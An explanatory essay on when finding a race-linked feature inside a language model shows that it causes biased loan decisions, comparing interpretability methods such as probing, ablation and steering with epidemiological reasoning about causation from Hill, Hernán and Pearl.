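# When does finding a bias feature inside a model show that it causes biased outputs?

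## What a bias feature is and what it would mean for one to cause biased outputs

A bias feature is a pattern in an AI model's internal activity that someone believes makes the model treat groups of people differently. The idea comes from mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computations inside neural networks. Researchers in this field can search a language model for patterns that track race, gender, age or any other attribute. Finding a candidate can take little more than subtracting the model's activity on one set of texts from its activity on another. It is much harder to work out whether the candidate causes a biased decision, which calling it a bias feature already assumes.

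Suppose a bank uses a language model to screen loan applications. An auditor notices that the model approves fewer applications under names common among Black Americans than under names common among White Americans. She finds a feature inside the model that is more active for the Black-associated names and reports that it causes the unequal approvals, so the bank's engineers delete it. Both of her observations may be correct, but her causal claim could still be wrong. The feature might respond to the name without affecting the decision, while another part of the computation produces the lower approval rate. Deleting the feature would then leave Black applicants no better off, and the bank would wrongly believe it had fixed the problem.

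### Inside the model

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each one into a long list of numbers, typically several thousand. The lists then pass through a stack of layers (48 in Gemma-3-12B-IT, a mid-sized Google model). Each layer computes an update from the list at the current position and those at earlier positions, and adds it to a running total called the residual stream. The numbers the model computes at a layer are its activations for that input. After the last layer, the model converts the list at the final position into a score for every possible next token. An auditor can turn these scores into a loan decision by allowing only two answers, say A for approve and B for deny, and taking whichever scores higher. The gap between the two scores measures how close the decision was.

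A feature is a neuron, direction or subspace in the activations that tracks some property of the input. A neuron is a single number in the list. A direction is a fixed set of weights, one for each number, and the feature's value on an input $x$ is the weighted sum

$$F(x) = w_1h_1(x) + w_2h_2(x) + \dots + w_dh_d(x),$$

where the $h$'s are the activations and the $w$'s are the weights. A subspace is several directions taken together. Researchers look beyond single neurons partly because of work that Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, review, in which one neuron responded to several unrelated kinds of input.

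Definitions of a feature differ on whether it must be causally relevant. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, require a feature to be both predictive of the concept it stands for and causally relevant to it. Under that definition, an auditor would have to show causal relevance before she could call what she found a feature. Under a weaker definition, a feature only has to track something, so she can describe what she has found before establishing its effects.

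Researchers can use two tools to find features. A probe is a small classifier that learns to predict a property, such as the race a name suggests, from the model's activations. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite the activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. A person or another model then labels each feature by looking at the texts that activate it.

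Other tools interfere with the model to see what changes. Ablation removes a feature from the activations or fixes it at a neutral value. Patching replaces part of the activations in one run with the values from a run on another input, for instance the same application under a different name. Steering adds a multiple of the feature's direction to the activations to push the model's behaviour one way. All of these disturb the model to some extent whatever direction the experimenter picks, so a careful experimenter also runs a sham control, which applies the same intervention to a random or irrelevant direction of equal size.

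### The paired-name audit

An investigation starts by checking that the bias exists. This means measuring the outcome gap, the difference in decisions between inputs that differ only in a sensitive attribute. The standard method comes from labour economics. In *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?*, Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004) answered more than 1,300 help-wanted ads in Boston and Chicago with 4,870 fictitious resumes. They usually sent each employer two stronger and two weaker resumes, and randomly gave one of each kind a distinctively African-American name and the other a distinctively White name. They took the names from Massachusetts birth records, asked people in public places in Chicago what race each name suggested, and dropped the names that people misjudged.

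Resumes with White names received callbacks 9.65% of the time, compared with 6.45% for resumes with African-American names. A White name raised the callback rate about as much as eight extra years of experience.

The random draw makes this evidence of cause. In ordinary employment data, a family's circumstances might influence both a child's name and the schooling the child later gets. Those circumstances would be a confounder, a common cause that makes two things move together though neither causes the other. In the experiment, nothing about a resume could influence which name it was given, so the gap can only come from the name or from chance.

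With a language model the design gets cleaner still. No employer could plausibly receive one resume twice under two names, so Bertrand and Mullainathan had to compare averages. An auditor can submit the very same application to a model twice, change only the name, and read off the effect for that one application. (She still needs many names, since any single one may have quirks that have nothing to do with race.)

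The name is also the only thing the experiment manipulates. Bertrand and Mullainathan acknowledged this and checked the most obvious alternative explanation, that employers were reacting to the social class a name suggests. If so, names whose bearers tended to have better-educated mothers should have drawn more callbacks. Within each of the four groups by race and sex, the correlation between mothers' education and callbacks was weakly negative.

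The average gap in callbacks does not show how the name produced its effect. Economists mainly propose that employers either dislike hiring Black workers or use race as a stand-in for skills they cannot observe, and either would produce that gap. Neither theory easily explains why a stronger resume raised callbacks from 8.50% to 10.79% for White names but only from 6.19% to 6.70% for African-American names. Bertrand and Mullainathan suggested that some employers may stop reading when they reach the name, but this was a guess, since they could observe only callbacks, not how employers read resumes.

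A name audit of a language model, like one of employers, doesn't show how the name affects the decision. The name might change how much weight the model gives to the applicant's income, or it might lower the approval score directly. But an investigator can look inside a model and intervene on it, which she can't do with employers. She hopes to find a mediator, something through which a cause acts on an outcome. The bank's auditor was in effect claiming that her feature mediates the effect of the name on the decision.

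### An invented loan model

In a hypothetical example, a lender's model judges 1,000 applications twice each, once with a White-associated name and once with a Black-associated name. F, a direction in one of the model's middle layers, responds to the names.

| | White-associated name | Black-associated name | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applications approved | 400 (40%) | 340 (34%) | 60 (6 points) |
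| Average value of F | 0.5 | 2.0 | 1.5 |

F varies from one application to the next, but no application the lender has ever received pushes it above 4.

The 60 lost approvals are a net figure. Perhaps 60 applications lost their approval when the name changed and none gained it, or 100 lost it and 40 gained it. Whatever the split, chance is a poor explanation. The evidence against chance is weakest if no application succeeds under both names, so that 400 succeed only under the White-associated name and 340 only under the other. Even then, McNemar's test for paired yes-or-no outcomes gives a p-value of about 0.03.

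The name affects both F and the approvals, so it confounds the relation between them, which is what the auditor cares about. Over the 2,000 runs, high values of F would tend to occur with denials even if no later layer used F, so this correlation alone doesn't show that F affects approvals. Epidemiologists face the same problem whenever an exposure and a disease occur together, and Austin Bradford Hill's viewpoints are their best-known aid for judging such cases.

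### Five claims about one feature

"F causes the bias" can stand for at least five different claims, and a different observation would sink each of them.

*F is present.* Its value differs systematically with the racial association of the name, as the averages of 0.5 and 2.0 indicate. The claim fails if the difference disappears on names that the auditor did not use to find F, or if two batches of White-associated names differ just as much. Ruling out one particular feature is easier than showing that a model holds no information about race anywhere. Barez and colleagues warn against concluding from a probe's low accuracy that a property is absent, since the probe may be too simple to detect it.

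*The model uses F.* The scores that later layers compute for approve and deny depend on the value of F within its ordinary range. F can be present without being used, because activations can contain information left over from earlier processing that no later step uses. The claim would be refuted if the auditor could set F anywhere between 0 and 4, changing nothing else, and neither score moved. That result would rule out only F as the source of a gap, because the model may carry the same information about the name in a second place, and a gap could arise from there.

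*Changing F can change decisions.* Some value of F turns an approval into a denial, or the reverse. An auditor would have to drop this claim if no setting, however extreme, flipped more decisions than a sham control of the same size. This claim and the claim that the model uses F don't imply each other. A feature that the model uses all the time may shift scores slightly without ever changing a decision. Conversely, forcing F to 40, ten times its natural maximum, might flip many decisions by putting the model into a state that no real application produces.

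*F produces the outcome gap actually seen.* The bank's auditor made this claim in her report. It is far more specific than the claims above because it concerns these 1,000 applications, the values F takes on them, and the 60 lost approvals. One way to test it is to rerun each application under its Black-associated name while holding F at the value it had under the White-associated one. If the model still approves 340, F does not produce the gap, even if it tracks the names closely and steering it changes the outputs dramatically. If approvals recover only partly, say to 370, that would suggest that F produces some of the gap and that the rest arises another way.

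*The finding holds beyond the cases tested.* A lender wants to know whether the finding applies to next year's applicants, and a regulator may want to know whether it applies to other lenders' models. This claim is refuted if the auditor repeats the test with new names, a reworded prompt or another kind of loan, and the effect of F disappears or changes sign. One such failure limits how far the original result can be generalized but doesn't undo it.

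In real models too, one of these claims can be true while another is false. *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (Tripathy and Buckmann, 2026) tested Gemma-3-12B-IT on 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications and found almost no gap in outcomes. The model approved 27.27% of applications under White-associated names and 27.13% under Black-associated ones. Only 22 pairs got different decisions, 12 favouring the White-associated name and 10 the Black-associated one (p = 0.83).

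Inside the model, however, Tripathy and Buckmann found a direction linked to race. They computed it by subtracting the activations for one group of names from those for the other and averaging over the pairs. The difference grew through the layers almost to the end. They then added this direction, at 40 times the average difference between the groups, to the activations for 32 approved applications with White-associated names. In the most sensitive middle layers, this turned nearly all of the approvals into denials. A direction built from two sets of names from the same racial group was much smaller and flipped far fewer decisions. They also searched four layers with sparse autoencoders and found no individual feature they could identify with race.

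That model therefore has a race-linked direction, and changing it can change decisions. But those mortgage decisions had no outcome gap for the direction to cause, so it is not a bias feature there. The steering result also did not hold consistently across other models. In Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba, decisions for applicants with Black-associated names flipped most easily.

It is harder to tell whether Gemma uses the direction. Tripathy and Buckmann infer from the equal approval rates and score margins that Gemma does not use demographic information in these decisions. This is reasonable, but the averages would also be equal if two influences cancelled out, and changing the name did change 22 decisions. Their steering experiments cannot settle the question either, because even the weakest steering they tried was five times the average difference between the groups.

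## How epidemiologists decide whether an association is a cause

Epidemiologists have long faced the kind of question that Gemma's race-linked direction leaves open. They see two things occur together, such as a habit and a disease, and have to decide whether changing the first would change the second. They usually define a cause by comparing what happens with what would have happened otherwise. *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* illustrates this with an umbrella. Saying that the umbrella kept someone dry means that she would have got wet without it, or at least been more likely to.

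For a medical treatment, write $Y^{1}$ for what would happen to a patient who gets it and $Y^{0}$ for what would happen to the same patient without it, counting death as 1 and survival as 0. The average effect on the risk of death is

$$E[Y^{1}] - E[Y^{0}],$$

where $E$ is the average over all patients. Nobody can observe this directly, because each patient either gets the treatment or doesn't. Hospital records give a different quantity,

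$$E[Y \mid A=1] - E[Y \mid A=0],$$

which is the death rate of the patients who got the treatment ($A=1$) minus the death rate of those who did not ($A=0$). The two quantities agree if both groups would have fared equally well under the same treatment. Random assignment makes that true apart from chance, which is why Bertrand and Mullainathan could read their gap in callbacks as an effect of the names. Without random assignment, the groups may differ from the start.

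The textbook *Causal Inference* (Hernán and Robins, 2024) uses an invented group of 20 heart patients to show how confounding can produce an association without causation. Of the 13 who received a transplant, 7 died (54%), compared with 3 of the other 7 (43%), so transplants look harmful. But the doctors had given hearts to 9 of the 12 patients in critical condition and to only 4 of the 8 others. Two thirds of the critical patients died with or without a transplant, as did a quarter of the rest. The transplants made no difference to the death rate, and the severity of the illness explains the whole gap. Comparing patients of equal severity solves the problem only if there are no other confounders. If the doctors also preferred to give hearts to nonsmokers, the comparison would be wrong again, and data on severity could not reveal the error.

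An association can also arise because the supposed effect produces the supposed cause. In *The Environment and Disease*, Hill (1965) asked whether a particular diet leads to a disease or the early stages of the disease lead people to eat that way.

Selection bias is harder to spot. Hill borrowed an example in which researchers ask patients admitted for ulcer surgery about recent crises at home, and compare them with patients admitted for hernia repair. A man with a perforated ulcer has to go to hospital at once even if his wife has just left him, but a man with a hernia can put off his operation. The comparison therefore misses hernia patients who postponed surgery because of a crisis, so crises will seem to cause ulcers even if they don't. Interpretability researchers risk a similar error when they label a feature from the texts that activate it most strongly, since the label may not fit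 the many texts that activate it weakly.

### Hill's nine viewpoints

Hill was a medical statistician known for his work with Richard Doll on smoking and lung cancer. In a 1965 lecture, he discussed what to consider before calling an association causal when it is too clear to put down to chance. He offered nine viewpoints, and most have some counterpart for a feature inside a model.

| Viewpoint | Question about an exposure and a disease | Question about a feature and a decision | Does it carry over? |
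|---|---|---|---|
| Strength | Is the disease much more common among exposed people? | How closely does the feature go with the decision? | Poorly, since many features can track the same name |
| Consistency | Do other researchers, places and methods give the same answer? | Do other prompts, tasks and models? | Yes |
| Specificity | Does the association hold only for certain workers and diseases? | Does the feature affect only the decisions in question? | Partly |
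| Temporality | Does the exposure come before the disease? | Does the model compute the feature before the decision? | Yes, and the answer is nearly free |
| Biological gradient | Does more exposure go with more disease? | Do higher values of the feature go with more denials? | Yes |
| Plausibility | Does a known biological mechanism fit? | Does a known computation in later layers fit? | Weakly, since researchers know few such computations |
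| Coherence | Does a causal reading fit the other facts about the disease? | Does it fit the other facts about the model? | Yes |
| Experiment | Does removing the exposure reduce the disease? | Does changing the feature change decisions? | Yes, and it is cheap |
| Analogy | Has a similar exposure caused a similar disease? | Has a similar feature caused bias in another model? | Weakly |

Hill put strength first. Cigarette smokers died of lung cancer at nine to ten times the rate of nonsmokers. If something other than smoking explained this, Hill argued, it would have to go so closely with smoking that researchers should easily detect it. Jerome Cornfield and colleagues had made the argument exact in 1959. Suppose that smoking does nothing and a hidden trait causes the extra deaths. A fraction $p_1$ of smokers and a smaller fraction $p_0$ of nonsmokers have the trait. People with it die at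 rate $r_1$, and people without it at a lower rate $r_0$. Then the ratio of the two groups' death rates satisfies

$$\frac{p_1r_1+(1-p_1)r_0}{p_0r_1+(1-p_0)r_0} \le \frac{p_1}{p_0}.$$

To explain a ninefold difference in deaths, the trait would have to be at least nine times as common among smokers. Deaths from coronary thrombosis, though, were at most about twice as common among smokers. Hill believed smoking was a cause there too, but admitted it was much easier to imagine diet or lack of exercise as the real explanation.

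This argument is much weaker inside a model. In the loan model the confounder is the name, and F is a candidate because it correlates closely with the name. Many other directions may too. If a second direction, G, tracked the names as well as F does, its correlation with denials would be about as strong. The model might use only G, and we couldn't tell that from the strength of F's correlation.

Temporality is much easier to establish in a model than in medicine. In a forward pass, which is one run of the model from input to output, layer 10 can affect layer 30 but never the reverse, so the final decision cannot have caused a feature in a middle layer. This stops being true once the model writes several words, because each word becomes part of the input for the next, and a feature that is active after the word "denied" may only record the denial. Even within one pass, the model may have nearly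 settled its decision by layer 20, so a feature at layer 30 could come before the output and still only reflect that decision.

Hill thought that experiments could give the strongest support for a causal claim, but he expected them to be available only occasionally. A factory might reduce the dust in a workshop and see whether its workers fell ill less often. An auditor can change F for all 1,000 loan applications and see whether the decisions change, so she has little reason to rely on a correlation alone.

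Hill was wary of demanding plausibility because it depends on what biologists know at the time. He recalled a nineteenth-century essayist who thought it absurd for a ship's passenger to blame his typhus on vermin, although lice do spread typhus. With features, the danger is more often that people accept a cause too readily, because a feature labelled "race" seems a plausible cause of bias whatever the model does with it. Coherence is more useful. For instance, Gemma's nearly equal approval rates do not fit the idea that its race-linked direction causes biased mortgage decisions.

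Analogy deserves the least weight. Hill's example was that after thalidomide and rubella, doctors would be right to accept weaker evidence that another drug or virus was harmful in pregnancy. *Pediatric acute kidney injury and adverse health outcomes* points out that with a little creativity people can now find an analogy for anything. Analogies between language models also call for caution, since Gemma and Qwen responded differently to steering along a race-linked direction even though the two models are similar in size.

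Hill said that none of his viewpoints could settle whether an association is causal and that none was indispensable, so the rows of this table should not be added up into a score. People have used the viewpoints as a checklist anyway. *Dietary Glycemic Index and Load and the Risk of Type 2 Diabetes* awards one point for each viewpoint that the evidence satisfies and treats a total of seven to nine as high confidence in causation. According to the Milbank Memorial Fund, lawyers sometimes cite the list when asking judges to disqualify the other side's experts.

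Rothman and Greenland (2005) took the objection further in *Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology*, finding exceptions to everything on the list except temporality, which they considered part of the meaning of "cause". One of their examples is Down syndrome, which becomes steadily more common with birth order. The association is strong and has a clear gradient, but the mother's age explains it.

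Even if the loan model never used F, F could score points for strength, consistency, temporality, gradient, plausibility and analogy without any intervention. Those six points would count as moderate confidence on the diabetes review's scale, so a score could be badly misleading. Hill's question is a better guide: "is there any other way of explaining the set of facts before us?" The name is the obvious other explanation for the association between F and the model's output.

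### Associations that failed in trials

Researchers once had good reason to think that HDL cholesterol, the cholesterol carried by high-density lipoprotein particles, protected against heart attacks. People with more of it have fewer heart attacks, and there was a plausible mechanism, since HDL particles can carry cholesterol away from artery walls. Drug companies therefore developed medicines to raise HDL cholesterol.

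Barter, Caulfield and colleagues (2007), in *Effects of Torcetrapib in Patients at High Risk for Coronary Events*, tested one of these drugs, torcetrapib, in a trial of 15,067 patients. After a year it had raised HDL cholesterol by 72%. But major cardiovascular events were 25% more frequent among patients on the drug, and 93 of them died, compared with 59 in the control group. The trial alone does not establish the role of HDL, because torcetrapib also raised blood pressure, and that or another side effect could have hidden a benefit.

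Dalcetrapib was a cleaner test because it had little effect on LDL, the "bad" cholesterol. In *Effects of Dalcetrapib in Patients with a Recent Acute Coronary Syndrome*, Schwartz, Olsson and colleagues (2012) gave 15,871 patients either the drug or a placebo. HDL cholesterol rose by 31 to 40% with the drug and by 4 to 11% with the placebo. Cardiovascular events occurred in 8.3% of the drug group and 8.0% of the placebo group, a difference that chance could easily explain.

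Genetic evidence supported the same conclusion. Voight, Peloso and colleagues (2012), in *Plasma HDL Cholesterol and Risk of Myocardial Infarction*, studied a gene variant that raises HDL cholesterol without much changing other risk factors. Parents pass on such variants more or less at random, so carriers and noncarriers resemble the two arms of a randomized trial. Carriers had enough extra HDL cholesterol that the usual association implied a 13% lower risk of heart attack. In a comparison of 20,913 people who had had a heart attack with 95,407 who had not, carriers' risk differed from noncarriers' by about 1%, which was compatible with no difference.

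A later drug, anacetrapib, did help. In a trial of 30,449 patients, it roughly doubled HDL cholesterol and reduced major coronary events from 11.8% to 10.8%. But it also lowered other kinds of cholesterol, which is enough to explain a benefit of that size. HDL cholesterol remains a good predictor of heart disease, but raising it does not seem to be a good way to prevent the disease.

People who ate more beta-carotene, a pigment in carrots and other vegetables, or had more of it in their blood, got less lung cancer, so researchers hoped that supplements would protect smokers. *The Effect of Vitamin E and Beta Carotene on the Incidence of Lung Cancer and Other Cancers in Male Smokers* (ATBC Study Group, 1994) reported a trial that randomly assigned 29,133 Finnish male smokers to receive beta-carotene or not. Lung cancer developed in 474 men who took it and 402 who didn't, an increase of 18%.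 *Effects of a Combination of Beta Carotene and Vitamin A on Lung Cancer and Cardiovascular Disease* (Omenn, Goodman and colleagues, 1996) reported a trial of 18,314 smokers, former smokers and asbestos workers. Those who took beta-carotene and vitamin A had 28% more lung cancer, and the researchers stopped the treatment 21 months early.

The original association held up in the Finnish trial's placebo group, where men who started with more beta-carotene in their diet and blood were less likely to get lung cancer. Beta-carotene may have been a marker of other things about these men, such as how many vegetables they ate. The pills also raised the amount in the blood more than tenfold, far beyond what diet had produced. An auditor who steers a feature to many times its usual value is likewise testing it outside the range in which the association was observed.

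A trial failure in November 2026 was more puzzling. Lipoprotein(a) is another cholesterol-carrying particle associated with heart disease, and human genetics had long supported the view that it causes the disease (Campbell, 2026, *Lp(a)HORIZON, Oral PCSK9s, and 2027 Lipid Trials, with Kausik Ray*). The American Heart Association's *Lp(a) HORIZON trial* (2026) reports that the drug pelacarsen lowered lipoprotein(a) by 78% in a trial of more than 8,300 patients who already had cardiovascular disease, but did not change how soon they had a heart attack, stroke or other major cardiovascular event.

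The genetic evidence may have been misleading. Or lipoprotein(a) may cause heart disease, but lowering it in middle or old age, after the arteries have narrowed, may be too late. A person who inherits a low level has it for life, so "lowering lipoprotein(a)" may refer to at least two interventions with different effects.

### Saying exactly what to change

Miguel Hernán, an epidemiologist at Harvard, has made this kind of ambiguity central to his account of causation. The title question of his paper *Does Water Kill?* (2016) has no answer until someone specifies which water, how much, and compared with what. People die from drinking water that contains cholera bacteria, and from drinking no water at all. Hernán asks researchers to define the intervention precisely enough that no remaining vagueness could matter to the outcome.

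The textbook's example is a man named Zeus who gains 20 kilograms between the ages of 35 and 40. He dies of a heart attack at 49 if he gains the weight by exercising less, but not if he gains it by eating more. His weight is the same in both cases, so "the effect of gaining 20 kilograms" on Zeus has no single value. Researchers don't have to specify details that won't affect his heart, though, such as which direction he runs around a park.

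How much detail is needed depends on the outcome. Hernán and Robins point out that how an applicant gained weight may not matter in a study of whether obese applicants get fewer interviews, because the study concerns obesity as the employer perceives it. In a paired-name audit, the auditor likewise replaces one name with another and doesn't have to say what it would mean to change an applicant's race.

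"Remove the bias feature" is much vaguer, because it could mean several different interventions. Suppose that F carries the entire effect of the name in the loan model. For each application, the bank's engineers could hold F at the value it has under the White-associated name, and the model would approve 400 applications under either name. They could instead hold F at the value it has under the Black-associated name, and the model would approve 340 under either. Both interventions close the outcome gap, but the second eliminates 60 approvals and benefits no applicant. The engineers could also set F to zero, which is below the average for both groups, but we can't tell from the example how many applications the model would then approve.

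Even "set F to 0.5" leaves something open, since countless combinations of activations give the same weighted sum. Experimenters commonly choose the smallest change that works. If $h$ is the list of activations, $w$ the list of weights and $c$ the target value, that change is

$$h_{\text{new}} = h + \frac{c-F(x)}{w_1^2+\dots+w_d^2}\,w.$$

This convention is reasonable, but reaching the same value of F in another way could lead to different decisions. Dong, in *Well-Defined Interventions and Causal Variable Choice*, describes the same problem with total cholesterol. The same total can come from different mixtures of HDL and LDL, which are related to heart disease in different ways. (Dong assumes that HDL is protective, which the trials put in doubt, but the example only needs the two kinds to have different effects.) If F mixes the model's inferences about an applicant's race and her income,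 an experimenter who changes F can't tell from its value which of the two has changed.

Many researchers think Hernán asks for too much. *Causality and causal inference in epidemiology* objects that his standard would stop obesity, high blood pressure and even harmful gene variants from counting as causes, and would leave epidemiologists studying only interventions. Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who developed much of the mathematics of causation, replied to Hernán in similar terms in *Does Obesity Shorten Life?* (2018). He takes the effect of a variable to be whatever would follow if it took a certain value while everything that does not depend on it stayed the same, regardless of how anyone might bring that about. For instance, the air pressure in a tyre affects how bumpy a ride is, although nobody can change the pressure without changing the tyre's volume, its temperature or the amount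 of air in it.

The disagreement between Hernán and Pearl matters less for models than for people. Pearl imagines Nature making an ideal change to a human body, but an experimenter can actually make such a change to a network by overwriting one quantity and letting later layers respond. She still has to choose the quantity first. Pearl himself says that obesity should ideally be treated as a collection of many factors, and that body mass index is a coarse stand-in for it. An instruction such as "at layer 24, set F to the value it had for this application under the other name, by the smallest possible change" should satisfy both Hernán and Pearl. "Remove the bias feature" would satisfy neither, because it doesn't define the intervention or the variable precisely enough.

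### Association, intervention and counterfactual

Pearl also sorts causal questions into three levels. The first is about association, or whether two things go together. The second is about intervention, or what happens on average when someone changes one of them. The third is about counterfactuals, or what would have happened in a particular case if one thing had been different, given what did happen. Evidence from a lower level is not enough by itself to answer a question from a higher one.

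Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, apply the three levels to interpretability, with a model's refusal of harmful requests as their main example. If a probe can predict from a layer's activations whether the model will refuse, then information about refusal is available in that layer, but the layer may not compute the refusal. If replacing those activations changes how often the model refuses, then intervening there affects refusal under the conditions tested. Other mechanisms may also affect refusal, and the result may not hold for new attempts to trick the model. At the third level, an experimenter takes one prompt on which the model complied with a harmful request and asks what change in the activations would have made it refuse.

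In the loan model, the correlation between F and denials is first-level evidence. Setting F to 0.5 in every application and counting approvals gives second-level evidence. Whether the model would have approved Ms. Washington, whom it turned down, if her value of F had been lower is a third-level question. The claim that F produced the 60 lost approvals depends on the answers to such questions, one for each application.

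Joshi and colleagues also examined how researchers word their findings. They took 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers and compared the level of each claim's language with the level of its evidence. About half could be read as claiming more than the evidence supported, though that share depends on how one reads a few common verbs. A researcher who writes that a layer "encodes" gender may mean only that a probe can detect it there, while a reader may think the model uses it. A reader could therefore easily mistake a correlation for a cause, but the count doesn't show that half of the findings are wrong.

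### What exact reruns leave open

Epidemiologists need all these methods because they can't treat a patient and also see what would have happened to the same patient without treatment. The methods may seem unnecessary for a model, since an auditor can run it on the same input with and without an intervention whenever she likes.

Because she sets F herself, nothing else in the model decides which applications get which value, so she avoids the confounding that affected the heart transplant data. She also doesn't need to worry about randomness in the model's choice of words, since the scores for "approve" and "deny" are the same on every run apart from tiny rounding differences.

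This also makes Pearl's third level, counterfactuals, easier to reach than it is in medicine. A medical trial's average result can't show what would have happened to one patient, because her hidden circumstances differ from everyone else's. A model's output depends only on the input and its fixed weights. The auditor can therefore find out whether Ms. Washington's application would have succeeded with F at 0.5 by running the model once more, provided the auditor specifies what else to hold fixed. Joshi and colleagues' argument that counterfactual claims about language models remain largely unverifiable without controlled supervision seems too pessimistic when the question is about the activations themselves.

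The auditor can't so easily find out whether the application would have succeeded if the model had not used race. Setting F to 0.5 may not be equivalent to that, and she can't check this by rerunning the model. The change might also affect how the model represents income, much as torcetrapib changed blood pressure along with cholesterol, or it might leave the information about race intact in G. In one respect her position is worse than Hill's. Cigarettes existed before anyone studied them, and two researchers could agree on who smoked, but F is a direction she computed from a particular set of names. A colleague who used other names or another method might have computed a different direction and called it by the same name.

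Reruns also don't show how the model would treat new applications. Even exact results for all 1,000 applications describe only a sample of those the lender might receive. Hill warned that repeating the same kind of study does not always add much, since "no number of exact repetitions" would correct the mistake in the comparison of ulcer and hernia patients. He gave more weight to similar results reached in quite different ways. The auditor would learn practically nothing from running the same prompts again, and more from testing applications with new names or changing F by a different method.

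## Why detecting a feature does not show that the model uses it

An auditor can find a feature like F without changing anything inside the model. She runs the applications, records the activations and looks for a pattern that correlates with the names. This is evidence only of association, the first of Pearl's three levels, however accurate the classifier is. Researchers learned this mostly by studying grammar, but their experiments apply almost unchanged to race.

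### What a probe measures

Suppose the auditor wants to know whether layer 24 of the loan model distinguishes the two groups of names. She runs the 2,000 applications, saves the list of activations $h$ at that layer for each one, and labels it 1 if the name was Black-associated and 0 if it was White-associated. Then she chooses weights $w$ and a constant $b$ so that

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w_1h_1+\dots+w_dh_d+b)}}$$

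comes as close as possible to the labels on part of the data. On the rest, she counts how often $p$ falls on the correct side of one half. This is a linear probe, and the count is its accuracy. The model's own weights stay fixed throughout.

Belinkov (2021) points out in *Probing Classifiers* that a probe's accuracy depends on the probe and its training data as well as on the model, so a score of 87.8% means little without a comparison. One comparison is the score from always guessing the more common label. Another is the score of the same kind of probe on a copy of the network with random weights, which can be surprisingly high because even random weights preserve a lot of information about the input.

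The probe's accuracy does not depend on layers 25 and above. If the auditor deleted them all, the model could no longer produce decisions, but the probe would be exactly as accurate as before. Its accuracy therefore does not show whether those layers use what the probe found.

In a name audit, the information is almost certainly present somewhere, because the name is in the prompt. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) distinguishes between whether information is present, whether a linear probe can extract it, and how complex a probe must be to extract it. A large enough probe could memorise the race each surname suggests. Its accuracy would then partly reflect what the probe had learned rather than what the model represents.

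Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much a probe can learn on its own. They trained probes to predict parts of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. For comparison, they randomly assigned each word in the vocabulary one of 45 tags and trained the same kinds of probe to predict those tags. Because these tags were random, a probe could predict them only by memorising which word had which tag.

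A linear probe got 97.2% of the real tags right and 71.2% of the random ones. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units got 97.3% and 92.8%. The two probes did about equally well on the real tags, but the larger one could learn almost any tags assigned to words. Hewitt and Liang call the difference between a probe's accuracy on real tags and on random tags its selectivity. Comparing layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can change which one looks best. ELMo's first layer gave slightly higher accuracy than its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but the second gave higher selectivity (31.4 points against 26.0).

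The loan auditor can guard against memorisation more simply by testing her probe on surnames that were absent from its training data. If she splits the applications at random, the same surnames will appear in both the training and test sets, and a probe that has only memorised names will score well.

### Present but not needed

A probe that passes these checks shows that the layer distinguishes the groups. The layer might do so even if the model's task never required it. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They trained some of the networks only on the 69,652 pairs whose main verbs were in the past tense, so tense could not help predict the answer. A probe still recovered tense from the activations of one such network 82.8% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. For a network trained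 on equally many pairs with mixed tenses, the figure was 82.9%.

Much of this information came from the networks' initial word vectors, which had already been trained on other text. With random initial vectors, the two figures fell to about 63% and 64%, still above chance and nearly equal. In an artificial task, Ravichander and colleagues inserted the letter "c" at random into half of the strings. The letter had no bearing on the answer, but a probe could detect it well above chance.

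These results show that networks encode properties they don't need, though a network might still use such a property. One trained only on the past tense might answer differently if someone changed the tense, and the probe couldn't reveal that. But the results do remove the main reason for inferring use from a probe's success, the assumption that networks encode only useful properties. Language models train on novels and news stories, where a name's associations help predict the next words. They probably represent those associations in a loan application too, whether or not the associations affect the decision.

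### Erasing a property

In *Amnesic Probing* (2020), Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues tested more directly whether a model uses a property by erasing the property and checking whether the model got worse at its task. To erase it, they trained a linear probe for the property, removed the probe's direction from the activations, trained a new probe on what remained, and repeated this until no probe did better than guessing. The model was BERT, a Google language model from 2018, and its task was to predict the word at each position with that word still visible in the input. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

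| Property | Accuracy of guessing | Accuracy of probe | Directions removed | Word accuracy before | After erasing the property | After removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of a phrase | 59.3% | 85.1% | 36 | 94.0% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| Type of named entity | 86.1% | 93.5% | 133 | 94.0% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Part of speech | 31.8% | 92.3% | 264 | 94.1% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Grammatical relation | 11.4% | 76.0% | 738 | 94.1% | 7.1% | 12.3% |

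BERT's activations contain plenty of information about where phrases start, but erasing it did not harm the model's performance. Erasing information about parts of speech did far more damage than the control, which removed random directions instead. The last row shows why the control is necessary. Erasing grammatical relations did a lot of damage, but removing 738 random directions did nearly as much, because BERT's activations have only 768 dimensions.

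Across the six properties that Elazar and colleagues tested, a probe's accuracy was almost unrelated to how much erasing the property hurt the model's performance. Six properties are too few to establish a general rule, but the phrase-start result is enough to refute the claim that an accurate probe implies the model uses the property. Even that result applies only to the computation after the erasure. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may use phrase boundaries in earlier layers and no longer use them by the end.

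A probe can also give a false alarm, because it may rely on something that merely correlates with the property. This is expected when the correlated information makes the probe more accurate, but Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) proved in *Probing Classifiers Are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that it can happen even when the property's own features are enough for perfect accuracy.

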